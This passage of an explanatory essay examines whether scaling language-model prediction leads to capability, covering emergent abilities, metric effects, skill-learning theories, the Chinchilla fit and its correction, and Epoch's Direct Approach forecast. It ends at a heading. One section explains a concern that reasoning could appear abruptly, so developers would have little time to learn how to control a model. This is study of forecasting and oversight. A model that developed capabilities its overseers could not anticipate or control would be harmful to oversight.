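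Gao needs a weaker claim, that with rich enough data the most efficient way to predict text is to model its causes. The crudest alternative would be a table that lists a prediction for every possible passage, but no network could store one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens. Any good model therefore has to find regularities, though these needn't be causes. For example, sailors could predict high water from the phase of the moon long before anyone had a theory of gravity.

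The weaker claim also assumes that training favours solutions that use less capacity. The loss doesn't directly reward this, because two models that make the same predictions have the same loss even if one stores its knowledge less efficiently. The preference has to come from the limited number of parameters, or from a tendency of the training method to find simple solutions. Branwen suggests that a large network behaves like a collection of many smaller models whose errors average out, which favours simple solutions. If memorising also becomes impractical as the data grow, as Branwen argues, the amount and variety of data matter a great deal. Enlarging the network without enlarging the data gives it more room to memorise.

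The argument also treats the resources a model needs as a single quantity, but a model needs both capacity to store information and computation to use it. The particle simulation is the easiest of the three Wikipedia models to extend to new kinds of text, but no computer could run it. A Transformer does roughly the same limited amount of computation for every token, so a model of people would have to fit within that limit as well as within the available parameters.

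Training also has to be able to reach a solution that models the process behind the text. It adjusts parameters in small steps, so a network that has already learned many text-only patterns may have no gradual route to a better solution. Branwen expects the switch from memorised sums to real arithmetic to be fairly sudden. A network could also represent causes where the text is varied enough to require it, and rely on surface patterns everywhere else.

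Gao took seriously the possibility that a model would learn only patterns in the text. Such a model would seem to understand the world until the world changed enough, and would then fail. As models grew and learned more of these patterns, fewer of the questions people thought to ask would distinguish them from models that did understand the world. Loss on ordinary held-out text can't distinguish them either, so researchers have to test models on unfamiliar cases or examine their internal workings.

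### The floor, the process and capability

In the strong capabilities scenario, a model reaches the loss floor, learns the text-generating process and becomes very capable. The coin example shows that a model can reach the floor without learning the process. A model can also learn the process without reaching the floor. Suppose a mathematician multiplies two very large primes and writes down the product followed by the two primes. The product determines the primes except for their order, so the loss floor for those tokens is almost zero. But to predict them, a model would have to factor the product, which is far harder than multiplying the primes. A model could therefore understand exactly how the mathematician produced the text and still have a high loss on it.

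The link between loss and capability was the main target of the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) in *larger language models may disappoint you*, written a month after Gao's post. It breaks a very similar argument into four claims:

1. More data and computing power will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the floor.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
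4. Each affordable reduction in loss makes models noticeably smarter.

nost accepted the first three and disputed the fourth. Most of the abilities that matter might depend on the last sliver of loss above the floor, a difference so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish it from noise. Scaling would then lead to general intelligence in theory, but perhaps only after 100 more orders of magnitude. This is compatible with everything Gao argued about a perfect predictor. It means that "close to the floor" on a chart of loss could still be far away in ability.

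Supporters of scaling could reply that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, but nost found the evidence ambiguous. A test that uses a prompt measures both whether the model can do the task and whether it can tell which task is meant. When a prompt asked GPT-3 to translate French without giving examples, it sometimes wrote more French instead. Adding examples fixed this, presumably by making the request clearer, since nobody learns French from a few dozen sentences. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples did only about as well as BERT-Large, an older Google model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 had abilities that prompts failed to bring out, or a huge increase in size had achieved little.

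In November 2021 nost added a correction. A study from that March had found a better way to extract knowledge from GPT models, which let them perform about as well as BERT models of similar size. nost had also predicted that larger language models would be useful but never smart in a way that GPT-2 was not. Later models proved this wrong. But laboratories had by then added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the failed prediction doesn't show that lower pretraining loss was enough.

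A model that predicts text can also have abilities it doesn't show. A good predictor continues a weak student's essay with the mistakes that student would make, and nostalgebraist saw much of language modelling as working out which abilities to hide. A base model might therefore have learned to reason like an expert but seldom do so unless the prompt suggests that an expert is writing.

Post-training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capabilities, because it can improve a model without changing that loss. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equally good base models, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as scores for the best open models overall. So a large part of the recent progress in these models came from something other than a lower loss.

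### What "scaling is all we need" could mean

Gao wrote that in the strong scenario "scaling is literally all we need". People use phrases like this to make at least three different claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

| Reading | What laboratories may change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe | Only the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power for pretraining | Base models stop gaining important abilities as they grow |
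| Any computing power | The above, plus the computing power for reinforcement learning and other post-training | Extra computing power stops helping, wherever laboratories spend it |
| Scaling with improvements | All of the above, plus better data, network designs and training methods | Progress stops even though laboratories keep scaling and improving their methods |

The same-recipe reading is the boldest, and is close to Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes a similar definition, on which researchers only need to scale a specific architecture that may already exist. The reading that allows improvements is the least bold, and is so broad that nearly any progress in AI would fit it. Branwen also describes a "weak scaling hypothesis", and attributes it to DeepMind. On this view, researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by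 one, and can then scale each part. Despite its name, this hypothesis is unrelated to Gao's weak capabilities scenario.

Gao's description of the strong scenario fits the same-recipe reading, since the model reaches the floor by following an existing scaling law. But some of Gao's reasons for expecting the scenario allow for changes to the recipe. If Transformers hit an obstacle, Gao expected researchers to get around it quickly, which might require a new design. If text had too little resolution, engineers could add images or artificial data. These are reasonable predictions about what laboratories would do, but they support the reading with improvements and don't show that the 2020 recipe would have been enough.

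OpenAI's later models show why the distinction matters. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. This fits the reading that allows any use of computing power, but it is not evidence for the same recipe, because most of the improvement came from changes made after pretraining.

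Computing power can't be moved freely between these uses either. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total computing power than GPT-4.5, and the research group Epoch AI attributes this to the difficulty of scaling up post-training quickly. Post-training needs a lot of experimentation and high-quality data, both of which take time. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it concentrated its post-training on a smaller model.

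Even a fall in pretraining loss may not support the same-recipe reading. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that. Their chart plots loss by release date, so it can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better data or designs. Pachocki argues that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This view, like Gao's, treats prediction as central, but it is compatible with all three readings because it leaves open how much the predictor's recipe has to change.

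## Why the scenario alarmed: reasoning learned last, with little warning

Gao mainly feared that the strong capabilities scenario would take people by surprise. Because learning shallow patterns lowers the loss far more than learning logic does, Gao expected reasoning to improve slowly at first, possibly over many orders of magnitude of scaling, and then quickly once the easy gains ran out. Gao doubted that the trend in the loss would change much at that point, even though tests and the model's own writing would show a huge difference.

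### A large gain in a small share of tokens

Suppose that one token in 200, or 0.5 per cent, depends on reasoning, and that a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 in those places. The model then learns to reason, and the probability rises to 0.9. Its loss on each of these tokens falls from −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats to −ln 0.9 = 0.11, but the average over all tokens falls by only

0.005 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 0.005 × 2.20 ≈ 0.011 nats.

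That is about 0.6 per cent of GPT-3's loss. By the 2020 formula, a laboratory could get the same reduction from 14 per cent more computing power. If the change happened while computing power grew tenfold, it would account for about 6 per cent of the fall in loss over that range, too little to see on a chart.

The same arithmetic explains why a model might learn reasoning last. Raising the probability of all the other tokens by about 1.1 per cent, for example from 0.500 to 0.5055, would also lower its average loss by 0.011 nats. Slightly better guesses about tokens such as commas and surnames are probably easier to learn than a general method of deduction.

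These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If 10 per cent of tokens depended on reasoning, the same improvement would cut the average loss by 0.22 nats, which would be hard to miss. The gain is also hidden only because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Someone who could pick out the tokens that need reasoning and plot their loss separately would see it fall from 2.30 to 0.11.

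Laboratories use the loss curve to plan. They can use it to estimate how well a model ten times the size will predict text, but in this example it wouldn't show them that the model had learned to reason. Years of weak scores on reasoning tests would also lead them to wrongly expect the next model to be only a little better. If each model used ten times the computing power of the last, the whole change could happen between one model and the next. The developers would discover it in a finished model, with little time to learn what it could do or how to control it.

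The public would judge a language model by its conversation, and Gao already saw the problem with this in disputes about GPT-3. One side argued that it must be superintelligent because its language was flawless, and the other that it was unintelligent because it reasoned like a three-year-old. In people, fluency and reasoning usually develop together, so each is a fair guide to the other, but a language model can be fluent and still reason poorly. Gao thought that people would therefore underestimate these models until the last moment, and might fail to make them safe even if they had planned for it.

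All of this assumes training keeps using the ordinary loss. Gao noted that an objective that gave more weight to logic would produce capable models sooner, but that nobody had gotten one to work well.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

By 2022 researchers had tested enough models to look for sudden gains. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, scores for such an ability stay close to chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance.

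Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers was one example. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step also helped only if the model had been trained with more than about 10²³ operations. Today's models do all of these tasks well, so the results are mainly useful as a record of how abilities appear.

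GPT-3 and its smaller relatives did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design or its training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model of the same general design as GPT-3, scored above chance after about eight times as much training computation. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly concluded that scaling didn't help.

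Wei and colleagues cautioned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can give smaller models the same ability. They also found a hint that some of the jumps were less sudden than they looked. On six tasks where accuracy had stayed flat and then jumped, the loss on the correct answers had been falling all along, even in models that scored no better than chance.

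### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this hint into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets L steps right with probability p^L. For ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step, in nats | Chance of getting all ten right |
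|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 82% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 80 to 98 per cent lowers the loss per step by only 0.2 nats, but it turns a model that usually fails the whole problem into one that usually solves it. The formula behind this assumes that steps are independent, which real steps aren't, though Schaeffer and colleagues found that it roughly matched the published jumps.

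They tested the explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models got a few answers entirely right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them strictly enough.

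Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that the whole was "greater than the sum of its parts". The institute's article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

This reassurance is only partly justified. Someone who relies on a ten-step argument needs all ten steps to be right, so the jump from 11 to 82 per cent is real for that person, whatever causes it. The finding is more relevant to whether developers would have warning. If each step improves steadily, they can measure the steps and anticipate the jump while the model still fails nearly every complete problem.

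Measuring the right quantity is hard, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They evaluated five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer was closely correlated with computing power for about 90 per cent of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the available options added up to one, the correlation was close for only about 40 per cent of questions. Scoring the answers as right or wrong weakened it further.

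Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and a tempting wrong answer 0.03. A larger model might raise these to 0.04 and 0.05, doubling the probability of the correct answer but still getting the question wrong. To forecast its score, a researcher would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes too. The Brier score, a softer measure based on the squared error in the probabilities, had made many of the earlier jumps disappear, but it was barely easier to predict once it included the wrong options.

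### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Gao's warning is about what happens as the loss falls, so it makes sense to plot abilities against loss instead of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave each copy 12 tests.

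On every test, models with the same loss scored about the same, even when one was small and trained on a lot of text and the other was large and trained on less. On eight of the tests, covering subjects such as trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, then began to climb.

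The choice of metric doesn't easily explain this. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave the correct answer, and it too started to rise only near 2.2. They also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and these all stayed close to chance on the four hard tests. A researcher with only those models would have seen eight abilities improving and four staying flat, with no sign that the four were about to improve.

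This supports Gao's claim that an ability can appear without a visible change in the loss, but two details don't fit the rest of the warning. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so frequent testing would have revealed the change early. The loss also kept falling well after it passed 2.2, so the models had started improving on exam questions and word problems long before they ran out of easier things to learn. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training text and tokenizer.

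At some scales, whether a model has an ability may also depend partly on chance, and a single training run is a poor guide to the next. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that differed only in their random starting points and the random choices made during training. On an addition task that tested longer sums, their results fell into two groups with few in between, even with a continuous measure of error.

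### Why some skills might come later

These tests show that some abilities come late without explaining why. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the kth quantum is useful on a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then the excess loss after learning n quanta comes from all those still missing:

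excess loss ∝ Σ 1/k^(α+1), summed over k > n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

This is a power law, like the ones researchers had measured. A model might learn each quantum suddenly, but the loss averages over so many of them that the curve looks smooth. Each later quantum also reduces the loss by less. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. With that value for α, halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

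They built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks to check that this could happen. Each subtask required a network to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. The network made no progress on a given subtask for a while and then learned it quickly. It learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

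On real text, Pythia's predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes, as if many skills contributed to each one. Only some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training.

The theory gives Gao's warning only limited support. It explains how a model could improve suddenly without a visible change in the loss, but it predicts that reasoning will come last only if reasoning is rarely useful. A general ability to follow an argument might help with novels, computer code and legal documents, in which case a model would learn it fairly early. Reasoning could also consist of thousands of quanta with very different frequencies. A model would then learn them over many orders of magnitude of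 scale, so its reasoning would improve gradually.

Compression leads to a similar order of learning. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a store with limited space, where a pattern is worth keeping only if it saves more bits than it takes up. A fact that takes 50 bits to store and saves 5 bits each time it comes up is worth storing only if it comes up more than ten times. Grammar helps with every sentence, so a small model should learn it first, followed by common facts and then rarer ones.

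Pan and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes on facts about invented people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. Small models learned only about the people who appeared most often, and kept giving wrong answers about the rest even after seeing the facts many times. Larger models also learned about rarer people. This is good evidence for the part of Gao's argument about memorising names. But the theory divides text into grammar and facts, and leaves out reasoning. If Branwen was right that general procedures save space, a model could learn a method of reasoning before it learns many rare facts.

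*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* offers a different reason for the order, based on distance. The connection between two tokens becomes weaker as they get further apart, falling as 1/n^β at a distance of n tokens. With P tokens of training data, random noise in the statistics is about 1/√P, so a model can detect only connections stronger than that. Setting the two equal gives the longest distance a model can use:

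n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

If the uncertainty above the loss floor falls as 1/n^γ with n tokens of context, the excess loss should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)) with the amount of data P. The researchers measured β and γ from the text, using trained models to estimate γ. For Wikipedia articles, β was 0.94 and γ was 0.27, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.14. For a collection of simple children's stories, the predicted exponent was 0.19. Both predictions matched the loss curves of models trained on the same text, without further adjustment.

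By this formula, ten times as much Wikipedia text lets a model use context about 3.4 times as long. That fits Gao's idea that models learn short-range patterns first, but the useful distance grows steadily, without a sudden jump to long-range patterns. The experiments covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, and distance isn't the same as difficulty, since a single sentence can require a hard deduction and a name repeated after 50 pages can be easy to predict.

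*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* comes closest to contradicting Gao. Arora and Goyal point out that most of a model's loss is the floor, so a small fall in total loss can remove a large share of the excess, which reflects the model's mistakes. Their example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know at once who "they" are. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats on that question, all of it excess.

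They then prove that, under their assumptions, a model's ability to combine several skills improves almost as fast as its individual skills. There are far too many combinations for the training text to contain, so a model would have to handle many it had never seen. They also write that most abilities improve gradually, and prefer the term "slow emergence". If so, reasoning would not lag far behind simpler skills. But the proof assumes that each text draws on a random set of skills, and that mistakes in understanding closely track the excess loss. Gao argued that the excess is largely trivia and that reasoning is a tiny part of it. The theory assumes from the start that this is false, so it can't show that Gao was wrong.

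Experiments support the idea that real language models learn skills in a fairly stable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested open models from four families on 91 small tasks at many points in training. The models first learned to copy text, then to make simple changes to words, then to recall facts and translate, and finally to do multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even when their training data were quite different.

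Liu and colleagues also built some tasks by joining simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. So reasoning tends to come late, at least in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but developers could often get some warning by watching for the simpler skills it depends on. The researchers could also predict when a model would learn a combined task from how similar the model's internal activity on that task was to its activity on others.

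### A critical point in an artificial language

The closest laboratory case of Gao's critical point is in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, by Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025). They invented a language so they would know exactly what there was to learn. It had a grammar, 900 things and people, and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Rules determined which properties went with which class, so a man could walk but a telephone couldn't. They trained a small GPT-style model to write sentences in this language, unscramble sentences, and build sentences from given words.

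Training went through three phases:

- After about 100 training steps, the model wrote grammatical sentences, but it was still poor at the other two tasks.
- At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, going from almost no correct sentences to almost all. Soon afterwards its scores on unscrambling and on building sentences jumped as well.
- Later, it began to learn which descriptions suited which things. It reached 30 to 35 per cent on this, although memorising the pairs it had seen would have given it at most about 20 per cent. It must have worked out part of the underlying rule.

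Lubana and colleagues explain the last phase with percolation, a theory of how networks become connected. In their network, every thing and every property is a dot, and a line joins any two that appeared together in the model's training data. At first the dots form small, separate clusters. Once the number of lines passes roughly the square root of the number of possible pairs, most of the dots quickly join into one large cluster. A class with 90 things and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, so this happens after about 400 lines. If a model can follow these connections, it can infer that a lawyer can be tall even if its training data never mentioned a tall lawyer.

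The theory predicts that with four times as many properties, the change comes after twice as much training. The results for descriptions matched this prediction. But for unscrambling, the delay grew much faster, in proportion to the number of properties to the power 1.5, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The experiment shows that a model can learn part of the process behind its text at a fairly definite point, and that this can suddenly improve several abilities. This is close to what Gao imagined, though the threshold was in the amount of training rather than the size of the model. Contrary to Gao's prediction, the loss dropped visibly when the model learned the new rules, although the total loss fell more smoothly than the loss on separate tasks. In such a small language, one rule affects a large share of the tokens. Ordinary text has so many rules that learning any one of them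 would probably make no visible difference to the loss.

### What the loss can forecast

The loss may be a poor guide to ability in general, not just to sudden changes. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, moved erratically, went up and then down, got worse or showed no trend.

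Small choices could change the result. Researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text using a test of conversational question answering. Which models looked better depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web text or on computer code. A test of common sense showed a clear trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices and different models. Some of this irregularity may come from poor measurement. One test seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too similar, and a trend appeared when Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider range of losses.

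The relationship is much more reliable when the training data are the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. This agrees with Du's results and explains part of the disagreement with Lourie's, since some of those comparisons involved models trained on different text. But laboratories keep changing their data, and even with fixed data, no one knows what a model can do at a given loss until someone trains one to that loss. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside the models.

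The evidence supports Gao's warning that a predictable loss doesn't make abilities predictable. Loss followed its expected path closely enough for laboratories to plan around it, at least until OpenAI's began to fall much faster in early 2026. But nobody could have predicted from the curve alone that models would start to solve exam questions at a loss of 2.2 nats. There is much less evidence for the claim that models would learn to reason only after the easy patterns ran out, and then all at once. In the models researchers have tracked, reasoning came late but in stages, and developers could have predicted much of it by testing individual steps and simpler skills during training.

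## 2022–2024: Estimating how far models were from the loss floor

Gao's scenario depends on how close a model can get to the loss floor, but in 2021 nobody had a good estimate of where that floor was for text. DeepMind researchers produced one in March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

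loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant, 1.69 nats per token, is the estimated loss floor. The second term is the excess loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the excess from its limited training text.

### From a shortage of parameters to a shortage of text

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to plan a model called Chinchilla. It took about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. The formula gives these losses for the two:

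| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Excess from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Excess from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.99** | **1.94** |

By the formula, more than four-fifths of Gopher's excess loss came from training on too little text. Making Gopher ten times larger would have lowered its predicted loss by 0.03 nats, while ten times as much text would have lowered it by 0.12. Other laboratories had also trained large models on too little text. GPT-3 and Gopher both saw 300 billion tokens, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters saw only 270 billion. Chinchilla outperformed all three on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, over 7 points more than Gopher, although its predicted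 loss was less than 0.06 nats lower.

Laboratories had built such large models partly because of Kaplan's recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues traced some of the disagreement between their results and Kaplan's to the way the adjustments to a model's parameters shrink during training. Engineers usually schedule this shrinking in advance, and a model does best if the schedule ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so they measured the loss for smaller amounts of text partway through the schedule, when it was higher than in a run planned for that length. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

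Hoffmann advised doubling the training text whenever the number of parameters doubles, and Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio stays nearly constant at any scale because the two exponents are nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds when the assumptions behind it are changed. The advice made Gao's scenario more demanding, because a model with 175 trillion parameters, 1,000 times as many as GPT-3, would need 3.5 quadrillion tokens of text, 2,500 times as many as Chinchilla used.

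### A floor that nobody has observed

The floor of 1.69 is an extrapolation below all the losses on Hoffmann's chart, whose colour scale runs from 2 to 5 nats. Small changes in the curve fitted to those losses can greatly change the estimated floor.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed how far. They worked for Epoch AI and didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered the losses of 240 models from the colours of the dots in the published chart, to within about 0.01 nats. Fitting the same kind of formula gave them

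loss = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The original fit looked suspicious because it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Its error ranges were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The published paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit even worse.

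The original and re-fitted formulas give almost the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97 nats. But the estimated gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor is more than a third smaller in the re-fit, at 0.157 nats instead of 0.247. The re-fitted floor still has a standard error of 0.03 nats, even assuming the formula has the right shape.

The correction also changes how much more computing power a laboratory would need to approach the floor. If engineers divide computing power optimally between parameters and text, the excess loss is inversely proportional to computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.15 in the original fit and 0.18 in the re-fit. Cutting the excess loss to a tenth would take 3.3 million times the computing power by the first formula and 400,000 times by the second.

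Later work gives more reasons to distrust the exact figure. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula describes DeepMind's own models well, but that when fitted only to the smaller ones, it becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about fitting can change a study's conclusions. The fitted floor also depends on the type of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted a higher floor for models that refine a whole passage in several steps than for models that write one token at a time. The text's entropy doesn't depend on the model trained on it, so at least one of those floors must include something besides that entropy.

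Hoffmann's 1.69 also applies only to DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books, news and code, as split into tokens by DeepMind's tokenizer. It can't be used for the curves OpenAI published in 2026, whose floor is unknown. In November 2025, Badger and Neligeorge wrote in *Know Your Limits* that accurately estimating the entropy of language with ordinary language models was still computationally infeasible.

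### Small differences per token add up

An average excess of 0.25 nats per token above the floor is only an eighth of Chinchilla's loss, but it adds up over the many tokens in a document.

An ideal judge who knows the true probabilities of human text, p, and the model's probabilities, q, can use them to decide whether a person or the model wrote a passage. Starting from even odds, the judge multiplies the odds that a person wrote it by p/q for each token. If a person did write it, the logarithm of the odds rises by the excess loss per token, on average. After 1,000 tokens it has risen by about 250 nats, which makes the odds about 10¹⁰⁸ to 1. With the re-fitted excess, they would still be about 10⁶⁸ to 1.

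The judge needs only ln 99 = 4.6 nats of evidence to be 99 per cent sure, which would usually take fewer than 20 tokens. To keep the judge less than 99 per cent sure for 1,000 tokens, a model would need an excess loss of at most 0.0046 nats per token, about a fiftieth of Chinchilla's by the original formula. Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* gives the general rule that halving the excess loss doubles the time the judge needs.

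This calculation is for a judge reading human text. If the judge reads the model's text, p and q change places and the answer can be very different. Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance at each token of producing something no person would ever write, and is otherwise perfect. Its excess loss is only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats per token, but the judge will identify its writing at the first such mistake, which comes after about 100 tokens on average. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can write a long document without being identified.

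### The Direct Approach

In 2023 two Epoch researchers based a forecasting method, the Direct Approach, on the judge. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that a model is at least as competent as a human expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a software project. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced it, the AI must be able to program.

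The method has three steps:

1. Choose how long a text the model must be able to write before an expert judge becomes, say, 90 per cent sure that it isn't human. For a model that writes scientific papers, this might be the length of a paper.
2. Allow for the fact that human judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu divide the ideal judge's evidence by a "slowdown factor". A judge with a factor of 50 needs 50 times as much text as an ideal one.
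3. Calculate the excess loss that would fool this judge for that long, and use Hoffmann's formula to find the computing power needed to reach it.

Reaching 90 per cent confidence takes about ln 9 = 2.2 nats of evidence. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would need roughly 50 × 2.2 / 0.25 = 440 tokens, about a page, to recognise text as Chinchilla's.

No experiment had measured the slowdown, so Barnett and Besiroglu averaged their colleagues' guesses. These gave 70 per cent ranges of about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text that would make a model transformative, or able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens. With these values, the model needs a loss at most 0.0056 nats above the floor. By Hoffmann's published formula, reaching it takes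 about 3 × 10³⁴ operations, 700 million times as many as Llama 3.1. The 2024 re-fit gives about 8 × 10³¹, some 300 times fewer, because a bookkeeping error in a fitting program had distorted the published formula.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the estimate with forecasts of investment, hardware prices and better algorithms to give a probability of transformative AI for each year. The dates were very sensitive to the slowdown factor and the required length, according to *Now this is forecasting*. The first version of the estimate gave a noticeable probability that transformative AI would need no more computing power than laboratories had already used. Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust it because transformative AI hadn't arrived.

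They described their result as a soft upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A program that plays Go brilliantly may be easy to recognise from its moves. Similarly, a language model could write excellent proofs but use commas in a slightly inhuman way, which an ideal judge would notice. Fooling a human judge may be too easy a test, since a reader with a high slowdown factor might accept a long scientific argument that contains a fatal mistake.

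A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* raised two more objections. First, the fitted floor is the limit for one architecture and one set of training data, and need not be related to the entropy of text or to human ability. Second, people predict tokens much worse than GPT models do, so it is unclear why a particular loss should indicate human reasoning. Barnett had already answered part of this in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* by placing human-level performance slightly above the floor instead of exactly at it. That makes the target reachable, but it is still a target for imitating people, which is a separate matter from how well people predict text.

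### People as a yardstick

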